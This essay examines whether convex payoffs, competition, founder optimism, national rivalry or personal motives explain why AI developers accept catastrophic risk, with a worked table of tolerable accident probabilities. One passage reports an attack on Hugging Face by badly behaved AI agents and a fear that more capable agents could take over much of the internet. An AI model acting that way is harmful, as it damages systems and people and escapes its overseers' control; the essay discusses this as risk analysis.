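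Chinese developers have other kinds of owners. DeepSeek used money from its founder's hedge fund, not venture capital, to build the models that made it famous in early 2025. Huawei says its employees own it. Both still try to build the best models they can, and DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so it can't withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. These examples suggest that developers with different kinds of owners can have similar ambitions. But Chinese developers have been some months behind the leaders, so they haven't yet had to decide whether to release the world's most capable model. Their government's wishes may also matter more than the terms of their shares.

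### Which bold choices endanger the public

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause increased tail risk if it made the release of a dangerous model more likely, but it probably didn't make the company's commercial results more uncertain. A company that paused alone while its rivals continued would almost certainly lose customers and researchers. Avoiding those losses raises the company's average value, so an ordinary shareholder has as much reason to approve as someone with stock options, and a lender would probably approve too.

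Investors can also push a developer toward danger without wanting it to gamble. According to Mills, OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep offering somewhat better models to justify their valuations. Releasing frequent small improvements is less commercially risky than betting the company on an untested method, but it could still be dangerous if each improvement leaves less time for safety research.

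Using AI to improve AI raises both kinds of risk, as Anthropic has told its investors. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He thinks the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Anyone with a convex claim has a reason to want this research, because it could produce either a decisive lead or an expensive failure. The second premise is true of this decision, which may be the most important one developers make, but not of everything they do. Letting outside evaluators in, for example, should lower the danger to the public while hardly changing the range of commercial outcomes.

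Economists worry about a different danger, which Duncan Weldon describes in the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) as a concentrated risk to the whole economy. He writes that investors now fear overvaluation, too much money in a few companies, and circular financing between them. The largest data center companies are set to invest around $800 billion in 2026. Weldon cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of US output in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028.

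A crash would hurt people who never bought AI shares, so it is a public risk too. But it would happen because AI fell short of investors' expectations, and it would probably slow the development of dangerous models by cutting off funding. The theory of convex payoffs may predict a financial bubble better than it predicts carelessness with a powerful model. The bubble isn't clear evidence for convexity, though. Weldon notes that investors have often been too optimistic about technologies that did change the world.

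### When the claims changed

The most direct test is whether a company behaves differently after claims on its profits change. Removing OpenAI's profit caps gave investors more reason to take risks and the nonprofit less. The theory therefore predicts that OpenAI took more risks afterward only if investors had more influence than the nonprofit that formally controls it.

OpenAI had the most alarming incident of the following year, the attack on Hugging Face. But by Amodei's account, similar though less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, whose shares had not changed in this way. More capable agents are a simpler explanation for these incidents than the change in OpenAI's shares.

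One company's record over a single year is weak evidence. Suppose a developer averages two serious incidents a year, and a change in its shares doubles that average to four. If the average had stayed at two, the developer would still have four or more incidents in about one year out of seven by chance. Counting one company's incidents over a year could therefore miss or misjudge even a very large effect.

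Anthropic's listing is even less informative, because it happened only 16 days ago. If Anthropic had the same rate of two incidents a year, and the listing doubled it, there would still be an 84% chance of seeing none in that time. The listing also barely changed the founders' incentives, because the value of their stock already rose and fell almost in proportion to the company's value.

In September, before Anthropic's listing, current and former staff warned publicly that AI might kill everyone, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company should slow down. The staff spoke out even though employees whose shares depend on a listing have a reason to avoid surprises when it looks nearly certain. Weldon notes that cynics can see why developers might want to exaggerate the power of their technology before selling shares. Alexander has strong evidence against that reading. Amodei was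 discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and in 2017 he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would let safety slide.

Given these early warnings, Amodei's fear is probably sincere, but his shares may still influence what he does about it. Someone can believe in a danger for thirteen years and yet judge each risk more leniently when billions of dollars depend on that judgment.

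Some employees have put their fears ahead of their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too, and mentions dozens of others who left. But they are a small minority, and their departure leaves decisions to colleagues who are less worried or have more reason to stay.

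### What other motives predict

A rival explanation is that leaders believe their own company would be the safest winner. Leaders who believe this care who wins, and would accept a slower race if the other companies were equally careful. A convex claim gives its holder no reason to care about a competitor's safety, unless an accident would hurt the whole industry.

Anthropic's new policy contains two promises that fit this belief well. The company says it will delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can show it has contained catastrophic risk, until Anthropic can match their protections. It also promises to delay if it is clearly ahead and can't yet make a strong case that its own model is safe. Someone who just wanted the largest gamble would not make either promise. But Anthropic gives up little by making them, because it decides for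 itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and several developers release similar models within weeks of each other.

Amodei also says he tries to make competitors safer. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic loses part of its hiring advantage this way, which is easier to explain if he cares about the whole industry.

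The belief is also very convenient for someone with $20 billion in the company. If people come to believe what makes them money, then money and belief aren't separate causes. But Coxon, who worked at Anthropic and had shares to lose, decided that the company wasn't acting responsibly. So not everyone with inside knowledge holds the belief, and owning shares doesn't fully explain it.

Selection could produce reckless leaders even without unusual incentives, because the people most confident that they can build AI safely are the most likely to start AI companies. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 10%, and ten potential founders each estimate it, typically missing by five percentage points in either direction. The most optimistic of them would, on average, put it at about 2%. If that person starts the company, a convex payoff isn't needed to explain why they accept the risk.

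If this is right, people who run AI companies should give lower estimates of the risk than outsiders do, but the record doesn't fit that well. Amodei estimates 10% to 25%, and Hubinger more than 10%. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which Alexander cites, just over half put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more. Most of them were academics. Leaders may instead be unusually optimistic about what they can do. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that he would stop if he came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

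If rivalry between states drives developers' tolerance of tail risk, they should treat foreign competitors differently from domestic ones. A shareholder loses the same amount whether a customer moves to a company in California or one in China. Amodei does treat them differently. He wants companies in democracies to agree on limits, and wants the United States to talk to China about safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. In both essays he warns against letting authoritarian governments get ahead. But the export controls also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, which suits its shareholders. And rivalry with China can't fully explain a race whose leading companies are mostly American.

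The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports on a survey of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired senior officers. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, supported the survey. If the respondents' view is typical, a developer who cites national security as a reason to take more risk is more willing to accept that risk than many security experts are.

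Personal reasons can make someone hurry too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. A person with these experiences may want new medicine soon, no matter who invents it or profits from it. Such a person would probably be impatient with long delays but more tolerant of short ones that clearly make AI safer.

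A rough calculation shows why. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of dying each year and AI would halve it. Waiting a year for AI then adds 0.5 percentage points to that person's chance of dying. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, the delay is still in their own interest if it reduces that risk by more than a twentieth. The result is different for a thirty-year delay. Amodei holds a similar view. He opposes a permanent halt but thinks an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the danger.

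### How large the effect is beside competition

Preemption is the strongest alternative explanation to convex payoffs, because in models of a shared catastrophe, developers can race even when their owners hold plain shares and have no debt. The two explanations predict different responses to a rule that slows everyone down. A developer that races only because its rivals do should welcome the rule, while one that benefits from large swings in its fortunes, or leaves others to bear the losses from a disaster, should oppose it unless it would protect the developer's own lead.

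The September calls for a coordinated slowdown and Anthropic's stated reason for its February change both support preemption as an explanation for developers' tolerance of tail risk. Bueno de Mesquita said in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Skeptics suggest that Anthropic may have proposed slowing the AI race to protect its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning and preparing to go public when its chief executive made the proposal. Tournament models would also predict that a leader wants to freeze the race. But Altman and Musk responded favorably too, even though a developer that is behind should want to keep its chance of catching up. They may have expected little to come of the proposal.

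Anthropic hasn't behaved quite like a leader protecting its position, either. In June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, and complained that Anthropic had chosen to do the opposite (Willison, 2026). In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think Anthropic's call in June was a genuine attempt to slow down. A company would do what Howard describes if it expected its rivals to automate their research, but also if it were chasing an enormous prize.

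A developer gives up little by supporting a voluntary agreement. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and these sacrifices would be better evidence of its motives if outsiders could measure them. A stronger test would be how developers respond to a proposed law with real penalties. If they lobbied for it after seeing what it would cost them, preemption would be a much more convincing explanation of their tolerance of tail risk, whereas praising the idea but fighting the bill would point to convexity or ordinary greed.

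Ordinary greed deserves more attention than it usually gets. According to Quartz, Amodei wrote in January that the trillions of dollars at stake were the "trap". A large prize can motivate people even when the payoff isn't convex. Someone who owns a tenth of a company and expects it to earn a fortune has a reason to sell more and ship sooner, even if every outcome is certain.

To compare these forces, suppose a developer will be worth $1.75 trillion if it moves fast and nothing goes wrong. Moving fast carries some chance of an accident that destroys the company and costs other people $5 trillion, and moving carefully carries none. If no rival is close, moving carefully lowers the company's value by 5%. If a rival is close, customers leave and the company loses 30% of its value, though the 30% is a guess. The table shows the largest chance of an accident that each person would accept if they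 cared only about their own average payoff.

| Person deciding | No close rival | Close rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner who would have to pay for all the harm | 1.3% | 7.8% |
| Owner of plain shares with limited liability | 5% | 30% |
| Employee with options at $80, if moving fast makes a share worth $97 | 29% | Any chance short of certainty |

Limited liability makes an owner almost four times as tolerant of an accident, and a close rival makes the same owner six times as tolerant. The two effects multiply, so convexity substantially influences how developers treat disasters of this size, as long as their leaders think mostly about money. The rivalry effect would be larger if the rival might cause the same accident anyway.

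Options close to their exercise price have by far the largest effect, but the people who hold them rarely make the decisions. Anthropic's founders are in the middle row, as are the controlling shareholders of Alphabet and Meta. This is consistent with companies behaving similarly despite very different financing, since all of them have limited liability and close rivals. It also suggests that critics who blame venture capital or stock options have misidentified the cause, at least now that the leading developers are so valuable.

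The people in the table don't count their own deaths or anyone else's. The first row doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody could pay or collect the damages. That leaves the gain from moving fast, the belief that a rival would do the same thing with less care, and how much the person wants to live. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is about this kind of disaster. I think competition and faith in their own company explain much more than convex payoffs about why people who believe such a number keep building AI, and that convex payoffs explain little.
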